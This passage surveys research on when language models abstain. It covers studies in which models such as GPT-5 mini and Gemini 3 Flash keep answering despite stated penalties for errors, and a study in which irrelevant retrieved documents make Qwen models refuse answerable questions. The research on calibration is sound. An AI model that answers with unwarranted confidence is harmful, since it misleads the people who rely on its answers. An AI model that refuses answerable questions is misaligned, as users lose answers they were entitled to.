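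Models change their behavior much less when the prompt states a penalty for errors instead of a confidence threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) scored answers by Kalai and colleagues' rule, which deducts λ points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

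The tests covered models released up to December 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on three sets of questions. The hardest set was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain made little difference.

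Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score of all ten models, after scaling for the size of the penalty. GPT-5 mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

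Wang and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is often useful but that the models don't use it. However, every score was below zero, the score for always abstaining, and the improvement could come simply from answering less often. The models' calibration errors on this test were between 0.47 and 0.85, so even a model that followed its stated confidence perfectly would have made many mistakes that lowered its score.

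The results probably differ from phase 4 partly because a penalty requires the model to work out the threshold for itself. The tasks also differ, since Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single number.

### Announcing a reward for abstaining: I-CALM

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They told the model it would score +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked it for a confidence between 0 and 1 and gave it five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstained, it still had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether that guess was right.

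An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so a model that maximized its points would answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

The next table compares I-CALM with two simpler methods on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. One method tells the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know. The other asks the model for its confidence in each answer and keeps the most confident answers, up to the number that I-CALM gives. "Targeting" is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. The last column gives each method's score under I-CALM's point system, although only I-CALM's prompt mentions the points.

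| Model and method | Answered | Correct among answers | Targeting | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" prompt | 29.0% | 78.0% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 67.7% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" prompt | 70.4% | 67.5% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 67.0% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
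| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, "I don't know" prompt | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 42.9% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

With I-CALM, all three models earned less than the 0.40 points they would have received for saying "I don't know" every time. Their answers were correct less than 70% of the time on average, so they must have answered many questions when they should have abstained.

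Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves targeting by 28.7% over the confidence cut-off. This is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, so it depends heavily on one model. (Their appendix gives GPT-5 mini's identifier as gpt-5.5, which leaves some doubt about which model they ran.)

Changing the reward for abstaining is a more direct test of whether a model follows the payoffs. These are the results for GPT-5 mini with the full prompt:

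| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Answered | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 mini answered about the same number of questions in every row, whereas a model that followed the payoffs would answer fewer in each successive row. More extreme payoffs also had much less effect than they should have. With a penalty of 100 for an error, the break-even confidence is 99.4%, yet the model answered 69.4% of the questions. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, no answer is worth giving, but the published error rates imply that the model still answered about 43%.

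GPT-5 mini was also no more cautious on SimpleQA Verified, a harder test. It answered 73.6% of the questions, a larger share than on PopQA, and got 87.1% of those answers wrong.

Mentioning payoffs had an effect, though their size mattered little. When Zong and colleagues removed them from the prompt, the share of PopQA questions that GPT-5 mini answered rose from 56% to 76%. Removing the principles instead raised it to 68%. The full prompt had better targeting than versions without the principles or the abstention reward in 14 of 15 combinations of models and datasets.

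When the request for a confidence was removed, the model answered only 25% of the questions. Zong and colleagues treat this as excessive abstention, because targeting fell from 0.44 to 0.30. But the model did better under the announced payoffs, with its average rising from 0.34 to 0.42 points, and 74% of its remaining answers were correct. Asking for a confidence made the model answer more often, but didn't bring it closer to the 70% rule.

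An operator who needs a particular error rate can instead apply a confidence cut-off outside the model. Zong and colleagues describe a way to choose the cut-off from labeled questions so that, with 95% probability, no more than 30% of the accepted answers are wrong. For GPT-5 mini, with a prompt that offered no reward for abstaining, the cut-off was a stated confidence of 0.76. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labeled ones.

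### When documents move the boundary

In the tests so far, the model answered from memory. Many systems also search for documents and add them to the prompt, which can change what the model can answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using Llama models on English questions and Qwen models on Chinese ones, mainly with around 7 billion parameters.

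They sampled 16 answers to each question without giving the model any documents. They used these and the model's answer at temperature zero to label which questions it should answer. They then added ten passages to the prompt. They chose irrelevant passages that were similar to the question in wording or meaning, which made them hard to dismiss. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal, the share of answerable questions that it refused.

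| Version | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents led the original model to refuse more than a third of the questions it should have answered, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. The last version learned to answer from memory or refuse when the documents didn't help. It refused less often than the original model in the middle column, but more often when one of the documents contained the answer.

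Some of these refusals may have been sensible. The share of the original model's answers that were correct fell from 41.1% to 16.8% with irrelevant documents in the prompt. The label "answerable" means that the model could answer the question without those documents. If they would have led it to a wrong answer, refusing was better than answering.

UAlign and FAITH would have the same problem, because their predictors take only the question as input and would give the same confidence or knowledge state whether the documents were helpful, misleading or absent. FAITH's policy answers before the search, but its rectifier receives the knowledge state along with the documents.

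Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of measuring uncertainty. One is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Another is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. In the earlier examples, this gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for set C and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for set D. A third is entropy, rescaled so that 1 means complete agreement. The table gives Brier scores for the English questions, excluding refusals. Lower scores are better.

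| Measure | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, single answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Entropy | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.041 |

The gap was the steadiest of the four measures, scoring about 0.20 or less in every condition in both languages. Entropy became much less reliable on the English questions when all the documents were irrelevant, but hardly changed on the Chinese ones. Stated confidence improved with irrelevant documents in English but stayed poor in Chinese, at 0.441.

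The scores with a relevant document are very low partly because the document made the questions easier. A model that is right 97% of the time can score 0.03 by always stating 100% confidence.

To reduce over-refusal, Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty with and without the documents. The system uses the two values to choose between answering from memory, answering with the documents and refusing. With only irrelevant documents, the original model's over-refusal was 28.2% under this method, compared with 77.0% under a single cut-off on uncertainty. The share of questions it either answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. For the version fine-tuned with irrelevant documents, over-refusal fell from 46.2% to 17.6%. The method has to sample answers twice. Its thresholds are set using labeled questions, so they might need to be reset if the quality of the search results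 changes.
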